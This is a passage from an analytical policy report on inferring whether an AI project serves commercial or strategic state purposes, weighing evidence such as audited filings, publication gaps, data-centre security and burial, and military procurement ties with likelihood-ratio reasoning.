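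A commercial front becomes harder to maintain as it gains customers, because serving them, supporting them and improving the product all compete with the hidden work for chips and attention. An owner who cares mainly about that work will want to keep the front small. An analyst can check for this by requesting a large contract, or by tracking how often the developer updates the product and how quickly the product responds at busy times. Genuine businesses also run short of chips and neglect products, so one refusal means little. It is harder to find a commercial reason for a company to keep turning away profitable customers while its total compute grows, unless it is saving the chips to train its next model.

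### What a front would struggle to match

The commercial traces that are hardest to fake depend on people the owner doesn't control:

| Trace | What a front would need | What the trace leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| App and price list | A small team | Whether anyone buys |
| Reported revenue | Money passed through friendly buyers | Whether the buyers are independent |
| Several years of audited accounts | Auditors who are fooled or complicit | What the customers use the product for |
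| Thousands of independent customers | A product worth paying for | Whether it is the owner's main work |
| Outside shareholders | Investors who accept the owner's story | Whether the state has influence as well |

Anthropic's public offering of shares in November 2026 combined most of these. In June, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration document that the US securities regulator reviews before a company sells shares to the public. It published the document on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the base offering raised about $81 billion.

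According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, the filing showed that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to the end of September 2026. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the total revenue of about $35 billion. Some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, about $230 each on average. To fake this, a government would need thousands of companies to record false purchases in their own books and keep quiet about it, because real purchases would make the front a real business.

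If an S-1 contains false statements, investors can also sue the company, its directors, its auditors and the banks that sell the shares. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, counts 22 banks, 94 pages of risks and five classes of stock in the filing. American rules require audited annual accounts, though figures for part of a year are usually unaudited. A front set up after suspicion arose would have no accounts from earlier years.

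A large loss in such a document does not necessarily mean that somebody is funding the company for a purpose other than profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, almost five times its revenue for the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the loss came from accounting. Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its shares, so it had to record a loss when the shares became more valuable. Its cash flow for the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

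Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, nearly 23 times the revenue of those twelve months. The commitments run over several years, and Sacra reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. That growth gives investors a commercial reason to accept the risk, which an analyst who saw only the commitments would miss.

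The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic is a real business, but a real business can serve strategic ends. Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer, also has audited accounts and outside shareholders. Sacra reports that no customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which rules out a single dominant buyer such as a defence ministry. The five largest customers together provided about 25%, which would average nearly $1.8 billion a year each. If one of them were buying for an intelligence agency, that would be enough to pay for a good deal of secret work.

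A stock market listing also doesn't mean that outsiders decide what the company builds. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control through a special class of share. In his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A rival government could accept the accounts as accurate and still see that plan as a threat.

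The presence of such disclosure is much more informative than its absence. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 5% of commercial AI projects and 1% of strategic ones can show comparable accounts. Having the accounts then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 and lowers the probability of strategic intent from 2% to about 0.4%. Lacking them has a ratio of 1.04, which barely changes the probability. Many commercial projects lack such accounts because most companies are private, and in October 2026 even OpenAI was not expected to list its shares until the following year.

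### When researchers stop publishing

Flyorov inferred a bomb project from the missing fission papers, but missing papers are weaker evidence in AI today because most of the industry withholds research, often for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition as well as safety. Sutskever declined to describe his technical ideas in a 2025 interview, explaining that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely" (The Decoder, 2025). SSI has an obvious commercial reason for publishing nothing, since its ideas are most of what its investors have bought.

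General silence therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A sudden silence is more informative if one group stops publishing while its colleagues and competitors continue. The analyst first has to work out how likely the gap is to occur by chance. Suppose a group normally publishes twelve papers a year, at random intervals. The expected number in half a year is six, and the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. If the whole company has halved its output, the expected number falls to three, and the chance of seeing none rises to e⁻³, or about 5%. An analyst watching a hundred such groups would then see about five fall silent by chance. The real number would probably be higher, because researchers tend to publish in bursts before conferences.

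A group may stop publishing for commercial reasons, even when the gap is too long to be chance. The subject of the research helps to distinguish commercial from strategic motives. If a group stops publishing on cheaper ways to train models, its employer probably wants to keep an advantage over competitors. A commercial motive is less likely if the subject has few civilian buyers, such as picking out submarines in sonar recordings. The analyst should also check whether the researchers have changed subject, joined a start-up or moved to a state employer.

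An owner who knows that analysts count papers can let the group keep publishing minor results. This takes some of the researchers' time, and specialists may notice that the papers have become less ambitious or drifted from the group's main subject. They need a while to be sure, because papers often appear months after the work is done. If a group suddenly stops publishing on a subject with little commercial value, a ratio of 2 or 3 seems reasonable, provided that the researchers are still employed and similar groups elsewhere are still publishing.

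## Interpreting security, isolation and location

A company that stops publishing to protect its ideas will usually also want to protect its buildings, networks and staff. Tight security, like a halt in publishing, can therefore have a commercial explanation. The analyst has to work out which measures a business would pay for and which make sense only for an owner with more than profit at stake.

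### What outsiders can see

| Measure | From space | From open sources | Only from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and perimeters | Fences, checkpoints | Guard contracts, visitors' accounts | Who gives the guards their orders |
| Buried or hardened buildings | Digging, then entrances and vents | Tenders, building permits | Depth and contents |
| On-site power | Turbines, fuel tanks, exhaust heat | Air-quality permits, equipment orders | How long the site could run alone |
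| Travel limits on staff | Nothing | Speakers missing from conferences | The rules and who imposed them |
| Air-gapped networks | Nothing | Occasional hints in job advertisements | Whether the gap is real |

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A site with a cable running to it can still be air-gapped. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an isolated network that spans several data centres and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines.

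The most visible measures are also the most ordinary. Commercial data centres have fences and guards, and many generate their own power because a grid connection takes too long. Travel limits are harder to interpret, because a state might keep researchers in the country to protect a weapons project or to stop foreign companies from hiring them.

The remote location of a project's computers is weak evidence of its purpose, because developers put computers where power and land are cheap. It is stronger evidence of a strategic purpose if the researchers have to move there too. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the Manhattan Project housed its scientists and their families behind fences at Los Alamos. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that top engineers sent to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. A commercial employer would therefore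 lose top engineers by requiring such a move, and could avoid this by keeping the office in the city.

### The five security levels

A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and these levels are the usual measure of AI security.

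| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
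| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security and for protection equal to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker it must withstand as equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

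The levels are a rough guide. RAND based them on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They thank security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic for their help, which suggests that neither company had reached SL5 by March 2026 but doesn't commit either to the standard.

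Companies don't publish their security levels, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, although the practice was declining. Any company that allowed this fell short of RAND's benchmark for SL2. A careful business might therefore adopt the SL3 measures an analyst sees at a rival's site, though not every AI company has managed to.

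### Why a business would tighten security

In April 2025 the consulting firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the results of a year-long investigation into the security of American AI. The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists and a tour of a big technology company's data centre with former special forces soldiers. One soldier described an attack, censored in the published version, that would disable a $2 billion site and cost at most $30,000. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year.

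They worried about theft as much as sabotage. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. They also found that one Taiwanese company made 70% of the small controllers that monitor server boards, which would give an attacker a way into many machines at once.

Outsiders can't check much of this because the sources are anonymous, and Gladstone AI advises the US government on the risks it describes. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that OpenAI told TIME the claims about its own security "appear outdated". Greg Allen, an AI policy specialist at a Washington think tank, agreed with the general picture and pointed out that criminal gangs less capable than China's intelligence services had already broken into Nvidia. RAND had also judged that off-the-shelf products could not yet protect an internet-connected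 system against a determined and capable state.

Those weaknesses are reason enough for a business to spend more on security. At the costs worked out earlier for a 1,000-megawatt site, a $2 billion data centre costs roughly $500 million a year to own and run, so six idle months would waste about $250 million. An owner who put the chance of such an attack at 1% a year could justify spending $2.5 million a year to prevent it. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would stop the least expensive versions of the attack.

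Theft gives companies another reason for tight security. Harris and Harris cite public reports that a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and that a Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. Perrigo reports that they also learned of an attack in which intruders stole intellectual property from the AI data centre of a leading American technology company, which they did not name.

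A spy can do serious commercial damage without stealing a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques that improve a model. A company with no state ties therefore has good reason to search its offices, ban phones from some rooms and watch its staff more closely. If it takes these measures in the months after a theft or a break-in, a foreign analyst should treat them as very weak evidence of a strategic purpose. They would deserve more attention at a company that had suffered no known breach and whose competitors had not tightened their own security.

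### What profit doesn't explain

Some security measures cost a business more than they are likely to save. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms have little incentive to pay for SL5, because each extra layer is much more expensive than the last, while the national security benefits go to society at large. A company that reached SL5 would probably have had a government's help. But that help would not prove strategic intent, since a government might pay to protect a commercial company just as it pays for police.

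A company also can't serve the public from isolated machines, because they have no outside connection. Even the SL4 limit on outgoing data is hard to combine with a popular product. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets one megabit per second leave the site. Copying the weights out would take about six months. The same connection could carry text to roughly 600 users at once, if each received 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. Serving a million at once would need a limit about 1,600 times higher, and a thief who could use all that capacity could copy the weights out in under three hours.

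A company can avoid the conflict by isolating its newest model and selling an older one. RAND's benchmark for SL5 makes an exception for weights in production use, though RAND says protecting them needs more research. Thiergart and colleagues also see a commercial reason to isolate the best model, because they expect a frontier model to earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers' questions. The indicator is therefore the share of a company's compute that is isolated. An air-gapped hall next to a busy commercial service has an ordinary commercial explanation, but if nearly all of the compute is air-gapped, someone other than customers must be paying for it.

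Deep burial is the hardest measure to justify commercially. MAIM's proponents estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as one on the surface, so a site that would normally take two years would take six to ten. In the earlier example, a successful owner of a 1,000-megawatt site earned $19.6 billion a year against annual costs of $10 billion. Waiting four extra years would lose that owner about $38 billion, roughly what the site cost to build.

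An attack that destroyed a surface site would cost the same owner $57 billion, made up of $38 billion to replace the site and about $19 billion in profits lost during two years of rebuilding. Even if digging cost nothing extra and the bunker gave perfect protection, burial would therefore pay only if the owner thought the chance of losing the site was above two in three, and few businesses think an attack is that likely.

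A strategic project has reasons to avoid burial too. A state racing for a lasting lead can't easily wait until the 2030s for its computers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that frontier data centres are difficult to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A copy of the weights is much easier to bury because it fits on a few disks. A small bunker beside a data centre is therefore weak evidence of anything, while a buried training site would be strong evidence that its owner feared a military attack.

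### Does hardening confirm hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja draw a conclusion about intent from that fear. They write that if a state hardens its AI project while rejecting demands for transparency and negotiation, even after other states have begun low-level sabotage, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider stronger measures.

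But a state that feared sabotage would harden a peaceful project too. Iran made this argument about its Fordow enrichment plant, which the United States later bombed. Harris and Harris recommend that anyone building a new data centre for frontier models consult people with experience of sabotage at the design stage, whether or not the United States starts a national superintelligence project. A commercial site that followed this advice would look harder to attack without any change in its purpose.

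MAIM makes the problem worse because its threats give every owner a reason to seek protection. If, before anyone threatened sabotage, 10% of strategic sites and 1% of commercial ones had defences well beyond the industry's norm, the likelihood ratio would be 10. If threats then raised those shares to 40% and 20%, the ratio would fall to 2. Once rivals had carried out the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja describe, any sensible owner would harden its site.

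Their argument is stronger where it relies on the refusal of transparency, but a commercial owner may also refuse inspectors, who could learn its techniques from a glance at a screen. The test works better if the inspection would reveal little of commercial value, as with a meter on the power supply outside the building. If an owner refused the meter after rivals had offered to accept the same one at their own sites, there would be fewer innocent explanations, though the owner might still fear helping an attacker choose a target.

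### The complex south-west of Beijing

Outsiders know that there is an AI project at Abilene but disagree about its purpose. Almost everyone who has studied a huge construction site about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing thinks it is military, but nobody has shown that it has anything to do with AI.

The Financial Times reported on the site in January 2025, using satellite images from Planet Labs, according to Construction Briefing's *China embarks on construction of vast new military complex* (2025). El Cronista's *China está construyendo un complejo militar diez veces más grande que el Pentágono* relayed the report in Spanish. Work began in mid-2024 on about six square kilometres of land, where the images showed deep excavations. American officials believed the army was building a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders. A former senior intelligence official expected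 it to replace an older centre in the nearby Western Hills.

Visitors saw no soldiers, but signs forbade entry, a checkpoint blocked the road behind the site, and a shopkeeper called it a military area. The Financial Times also found no mention of the project on Chinese websites, where a commercial development of that size would have left traces. But some experts doubted the ground was suitable for bunkers. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite images, saw "several possible underground facilities linked via possible underground passageways" but wanted more data, according to The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing*.

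Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also hide a data centre for building artificial general intelligence. He gives several reasons. The site has plenty of room, and its military purpose would explain any amount of security. Underground halls would be invisible to satellites, and a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. Training also works best when all the chips are in one place. His preliminary search found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but he adds that a covert programme would try to hide such evidence.

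These points show only that a data centre might fit on the site. Deep pits, guards and secrecy are about as likely if the site is only a command centre as if it also hides a data centre, so they don't help to distinguish the two (the likelihood ratio is about 1). The amount of space is also less unusual than Webster implies. He compares the site's 1,500 acres with 92 acres for a Meta data centre in Louisiana, but 92 acres is the floor space that Meta first announced for its buildings there. The land around them covers about 2,250 acres.

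Timing also counts against the idea, because a government in a hurry to build AGI would want its chips running sooner than burial would allow. If a data centre of this kind normally takes two years to build, and building it underground takes three to five times as long, one begun in mid-2024 would open between 2030 and 2034.

The lake would not hide the heat well. A lake loses very roughly 40 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than usual, so a 1,000-megawatt data centre would warm a lake of one square kilometre by about 25 degrees. A thermal satellite could easily detect that, and people could notice open water in January while other lakes around Beijing were frozen.

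Analysts can test the claim by checking the complex's power supply and heat output. A frontier training site would need high-voltage lines and large substations, or its own power station, and would have to release hundreds of megawatts of heat. A finished complex with a supply of only a few tens of megawatts and no unusual heat could not be a frontier training site, though it could still contain a smaller hall for the army's own computers. The test can't be used before construction is finished, because an empty shell would look cold whatever its owner planned to put inside.

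A search that finds nothing should lower the probability more if it was more likely to detect a site. The figures here assume an initial 2% chance that the complex will hold a frontier training site, and a 5% chance that a search would raise a false alarm if it didn't. If a quick look that would detect 30% of such sites finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 1.5%. If a specialist study of the completed site's power and heat that would detect 90% of them finds nothing, it falls to about 0.2%. Webster's point about concealment is a reason to prefer the specialist study, but an empty result still wouldn't support his theory.

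### How much weight security deserves

The likelihood ratios in this paragraph are judgements. Guards, fences and on-site power have ratios close to 1. Measures against theft, such as phone bans and close monitoring of staff, have a ratio of perhaps 1.5 if they go well beyond what competitors do. Air-gapping most of a project's compute might justify a ratio of 3, which would raise a 2% probability of strategic intent to about 6%. If the owner faces no obvious threat of attack, burying a large training site might justify a ratio of 5, which would raise the same 2% to about 9%.

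The ratio for air gaps will probably fall first. If 30% of strategic projects and 10% of commercial ones now isolate most of their compute, the ratio is 3. If Thiergart and colleagues succeed in making isolation practical for companies, the shares by 2029 might be 60% and 40%, and the ratio would be 1.5. Analysts should compare a project with the current practice of similar companies, since a security measure that looked extreme in 2024 may be routine a few years later.

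The owner of a commercial site can fake strategic security cheaply with fences and warning signs, but a deep excavation is expensive. Hiding a strategic project is easier, because its owner can accept the protection that a normal business would have. It could put the work in an ordinary data centre above ground and let the staff travel. This increases the risk of theft and sabotage. It also makes it easier for a foreign service to recruit an employee or enter the network, and so to learn directly what the project is for.

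## Tracing military and intelligence ties

Even when an owner hides strategic work in an ordinary data centre, the payments, contracts and job changes involved often leave records that a foreign analyst can read without sending a spy. But nearly every leading AI company now has some tie to its country's armed forces, so finding one is weak evidence until the analyst knows what kind of tie it is.

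### Following the paper trail

| Record | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notices | What an army wanted, who won, often the price | Secret purchases don't appear |
| Patents | Which AI models military engineers build on | Engineers can use a model without its developer's knowledge |
| Co-authored papers | Who works with military institutes | Different people share a name |
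| Career histories | Who came from a military employer, or went to one | People in secret jobs leave gaps |
| Company registries | Owners, directors, parent companies | A shareholder may be holding the stake for someone else |
| Board appointments | Who oversees the managers | A seat doesn't show how much influence its holder has |
| Export-control lists | That a government has accused the company | Diplomacy affects who appears |

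McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) traced the suppliers of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, the largest public study of this kind. They used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found 1,560 winners. For those that had won at least two contracts, they searched business registries and company websites for owners and founding dates, and credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which left 338 suppliers.

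Of these, 243 (72%) reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions, but their contracts averaged only about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million over two years. Running a 1,000-megawatt AI site costs $10 billion a year by the earlier estimate, so that total would cover less than three weeks. The notices show that the army is buying widely, but contracts of this size could not fund an attempt to gain a lasting lead.

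The method's reliance on self-reported ownership is a weakness, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the 243 have indirect or hidden ties to the state. iFlytek Digital, which won most often among them, had belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that the United States blacklisted in 2019. In 2021 iFlytek reportedly sold its shares, but the new owners included iFlytek's own executives. An analyst who checked only for a parent company would have missed the connection.

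Requests for bids reveal more about what the army wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. Some were for systems to detect American ships and submarines, to help commanders choose targets, and to make deepfakes. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and none was for a major weapons system. The sample is much larger than that of an earlier study by CSET, the Georgetown centre behind all this work, which covered nearly 350 contracts from 2020.

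*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, examined whether the PLA was buying generative AI for intelligence work. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely attempts to acquire it for intelligence purposes. Fifteen more were plausible but too vague to confirm. In one of the three likely cases, a state shipbuilder's research institute asked for a tool that worked with an "OpenAI interface". Haver infers that it probably wanted OpenAI's technology, but many developers copy that interface, so the phrase may only describe a technical format.

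Patents are even easier to misread. A Chinese weapons institute patented a military intelligence model built on ChatGLM, which the Beijing company Zhipu AI developed with Tsinghua University. But patent applications from PLA institutes also name models from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so a mention alone doesn't establish that a developer has ties to the Chinese army. Military demand for a company's chips doesn't establish a tie either. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, military tenders from 2019 to 2025 included 540 requests for specific chip models, nearly half of them for two Nvidia models.

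### The cases against Zhipu and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which bars American suppliers from shipping to listed companies without a licence. The department said Zhipu's research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. It has continued to release models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The weapons institute's patent is consistent with the accusation but is weak evidence for it, because anyone could download ChatGLM.

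In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official added that this support went beyond open access to its models, according to Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China's military, evading export controls*. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and appeared more than 150 times in military procurement records (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not verify the records.

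A week earlier, Haver had also reported more than 150 references to DeepSeek in such records, and cautioned that several could come from the same document. The official may have been describing the same records, so an analyst shouldn't count the two figures as independent evidence. The references began in February 2025, within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model, as one would expect if military units were simply downloading it. Contractors also act as intermediaries between the developer and the army. One of them, TRS, says it has supplied military universities with an intelligence model based on DeepSeek's. TRS could have done this without DeepSeek's involvement, and it has a commercial reason to boast about its customers.

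The alleged technology services are therefore the important part of the accusation, and the US government has published no evidence for them. DeepSeek has not publicly answered the accusation. Reuters could not reach the company in June 2026, and it did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in October.

DeepSeek's legal status reflects diplomacy as much as evidence. An American government committee approved adding the company to the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by accusing Washington of abusing such lists to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek was not among the seven companies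 the department added in November over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

An order from July 2026, made public in October, requires American civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The concerns in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) are about servers in China and access to American data, and they would apply to a purely commercial company too.

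Appearing on a government list can also be weaker evidence of military ties than it seems. The Pentagon keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies", and WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports that the June update also removed ten. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says that the Pentagon cited their indirect affiliation with the Chinese body that supervises state-owned companies, and their projects with the industry ministry. Those grounds could apply to a large share of China's big technology companies, so an analyst should use the stated reasons as evidence and give the listing itself little weight.

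### What Beijing can find about American companies

An analyst in Beijing could compile similar evidence about OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI said he would help it understand how AI could strengthen cybersecurity, and put him on the board's safety and security committee. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve. They were OpenAI's chief product officer, its former research chief, and the chief technology officers of Meta and the defence software company Palantir. The Army said they would advise it on technology and stay out of work involving their own employers.

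The same month, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, and in July it offered Anthropic, Google and xAI the same amount each. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes this as part of a worldwide trend of commercial AI companies presenting themselves as supporting their governments' aims.

Suppose that 95% of strategic projects and 80% of leading commercial developers have some military tie. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which raises a 2% probability of strategic intent to 2.4%. These figures are invented, but the ratio can't be much higher as long as most leading commercial developers have such ties. An analyst should therefore compare OpenAI with other leading AI developers. Comparing it with ordinary software companies, few of which have generals on the board, would give a much larger but misleading ratio.

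### Customers and directors

The armed forces can be a project's customer, buying what it makes, or its director, deciding what it makes.

| | Military customer | Military director |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Many buyers, with the army providing a small share | The state covers most costs, whether or not anything sells |
| Who sets the research goals | The company, with some adaptation for the army | Officials, who can also stop other work |
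| Who holds the results | The company, which sells them to others | The state, or a company that needs its permission to sell |

Payments are the easiest of these ties to check. A $200 million contract, even if the Pentagon paid it all in one year, would equal about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026. A contract that small gives the Pentagon little commercial power over the company.

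In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Bego treats the dispute as a warning to companies that grow close to the military. It is also good evidence that the Pentagon was a customer rather than a director, since a director would not have needed to negotiate. But officials had reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to accept its orders and put them first. A customer with that power could quickly become a director, so any judgement about who is in charge should state the date it applies to.

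A small state investment can also bring more control than its size suggests. In 2021 an investment company with state owners acquired 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance said that the subsidiary handled only some of its video and information services in China. The stake was too small to matter as funding, but the board seat let the state see more of the business than an ordinary 1% shareholder would.

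Research goals are harder to trace than money. A company that adapts a general model for the army will usually keep its published plans and its other customers. A company under military direction is more likely to schedule its work around the army's programme, and it may cancel profitable products without a commercial explanation. Control over the results is more telling than either funding or research goals, because a state that wants a lasting lead can't let the developer sell the best model to everyone. Evidence that officials hold the model's weights or can veto a release would be stronger than any number of contracts. A safety review can also involve a veto, so the analyst would need to know the grounds on which officials can use it.

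The number of people involved helps to distinguish advice from direction. According to news reports, the four reserve officers each spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army, a total of 480 hours, or roughly a quarter of one full-time job. Thirty officers on full-time secondment to a laboratory would work more than 50,000 hours a year. A director such as Nakasone has more access than a part-time adviser, but he is one member of a board and no longer takes orders from the government. For a seconded team, it helps to know who pays the salaries, who assigns the work, and whether the officers take the results back with them.

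### Following the researchers

A government can keep a contract secret by telling very few people. A research programme is harder to hide, because the researchers had colleagues, published papers and went to conferences before they joined. If a dozen people know about a secret contract, and each has a 2% chance of giving it away in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 78%. For a programme with 300 researchers, it is about 0.2%. But if strict rules cut each person's risk to 0.1%, the programme's chance of staying secret for the year would rise to 74%.

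When a cluster of specialists leave public posts at about the same time for an employer they won't name, they may have joined a military or intelligence project. Start-ups can produce the same pattern, because they also hire whole teams and often work in secret at first. But a start-up normally registers a company, raises money and wants recruits to know its name. As with missing papers, the cluster is more suspicious if the field has few civilian buyers. It is also more suspicious if the specialists took a pay cut without getting shares in return.

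Scher's catalogue of methods for verifying a ban on certain AI research includes several ways to watch researchers more systematically. Intelligence services could use financial records to detect hiring, and talk to researchers and people close to them. With a treaty, inspectors could interview researchers with an official from their home country present, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a plant's staff. Inspectors could also oversee monitoring software on work computers, and check network activity and door-entry records, as companies do to catch employees with second jobs. Scher also includes lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening.

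A foreign service judging a rival's project could use only the methods that don't require the rival's consent. It would have to decide whom to watch, because Scher's widest definition of the relevant people covers tens of millions, including all software engineers. Watching people will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research.

Even a good screening method would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a service monitors 20,000 researchers, of whom 100 work on a secret project. If its method catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 80 correct alarms and 199 false ones. Each false alarm could mean months of surveillance for someone who had just joined a quiet start-up or taken leave. Scher warns that governments could misuse such measures for political repression, and that they could suppress legitimate research. Tracking the size of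 research groups, and looking up individuals only when a group suddenly shrinks, would intrude on far fewer people.

### Why the more open country looks worse

Contracts, board seats and job changes are easy to observe where governments and companies publish them, so a count of known ties depends on openness as well as military involvement. Suppose 80% of leading AI developers in each of two countries have military contracts. If analysts can identify 90% of those developers in the more open country and 30% in the other, they will report ties at 72% of developers in the first and 24% in the second. The more open country's industry will look three times as militarised, although the actual share is the same in both.

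The error can also appear when comparing one country's activity over time. In February 2025 China's internet regulator announced controls on online information about the military. According to War on the Rocks, an American online magazine, the controls greatly reduced what Western observers could read. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices between May and December 2023, and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. If its purchases then rose by a fifth but it published only half of the notices, outsiders would count about 750 and might conclude that buying had fallen by 40%.

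Secrecy weakens the evidence from finding no tie more than the evidence from finding one. If 95% of strategic projects and 80% of commercial ones have ties, as assumed earlier, finding none in the open country has a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which roughly halves the odds of strategic intent. In the closed country the ratio is 0.94, so finding none barely changes the odds. This assumes that strategic and commercial projects hide their ties equally well. If analysts could find only 10% of the strategic projects' ties in the closed country, but still 30% of the commercial ones, a published contract would have a ratio of 0.4 and point towards commercial intent, because an army is more likely to publicise contracts with ordinary suppliers than contracts for its most secret programme.

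Military and intelligence ties are easy to hide, since the state can buy through a contractor or classify the purchase. They are even easier to exaggerate, and companies that sell to defence ministries do so as ordinary marketing. State direction of a project is harder to hide, because the state must keep its officials, its money and its claim on the results out of sight for years.

In our judgement, a military contract or a retired general on the board has a likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.2. An unexplained cluster of departing specialists might have a ratio of 3, and a large seconded team that takes its orders from a ministry perhaps 5. If the state pays most of the costs and controls the results, a ratio of 10 seems reasonable, which would raise a 2% probability of strategic intent to about 17%. The last two indicators also show who controls the project, which is a separate question from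 intent.

An analyst comparing countries should estimate how many ties a search would find in each if their industries were equally close to the military, then compare the actual findings with that estimate. Using records that both countries produce also helps. Researchers in China and the United States publish in many of the same journals and attend many of the same conferences, so tracking who stops appearing there allows a fairer comparison than counting contracts.

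## Examining the training data

Training data can indicate what a model is learning to do, whereas contracts and careers only show who works with an army. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) point out in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems run on familiar hardware and software, and are distinctive because of the data they learn from. A model trained on thousands of recordings of submarines, for example, is probably meant for finding submarines.

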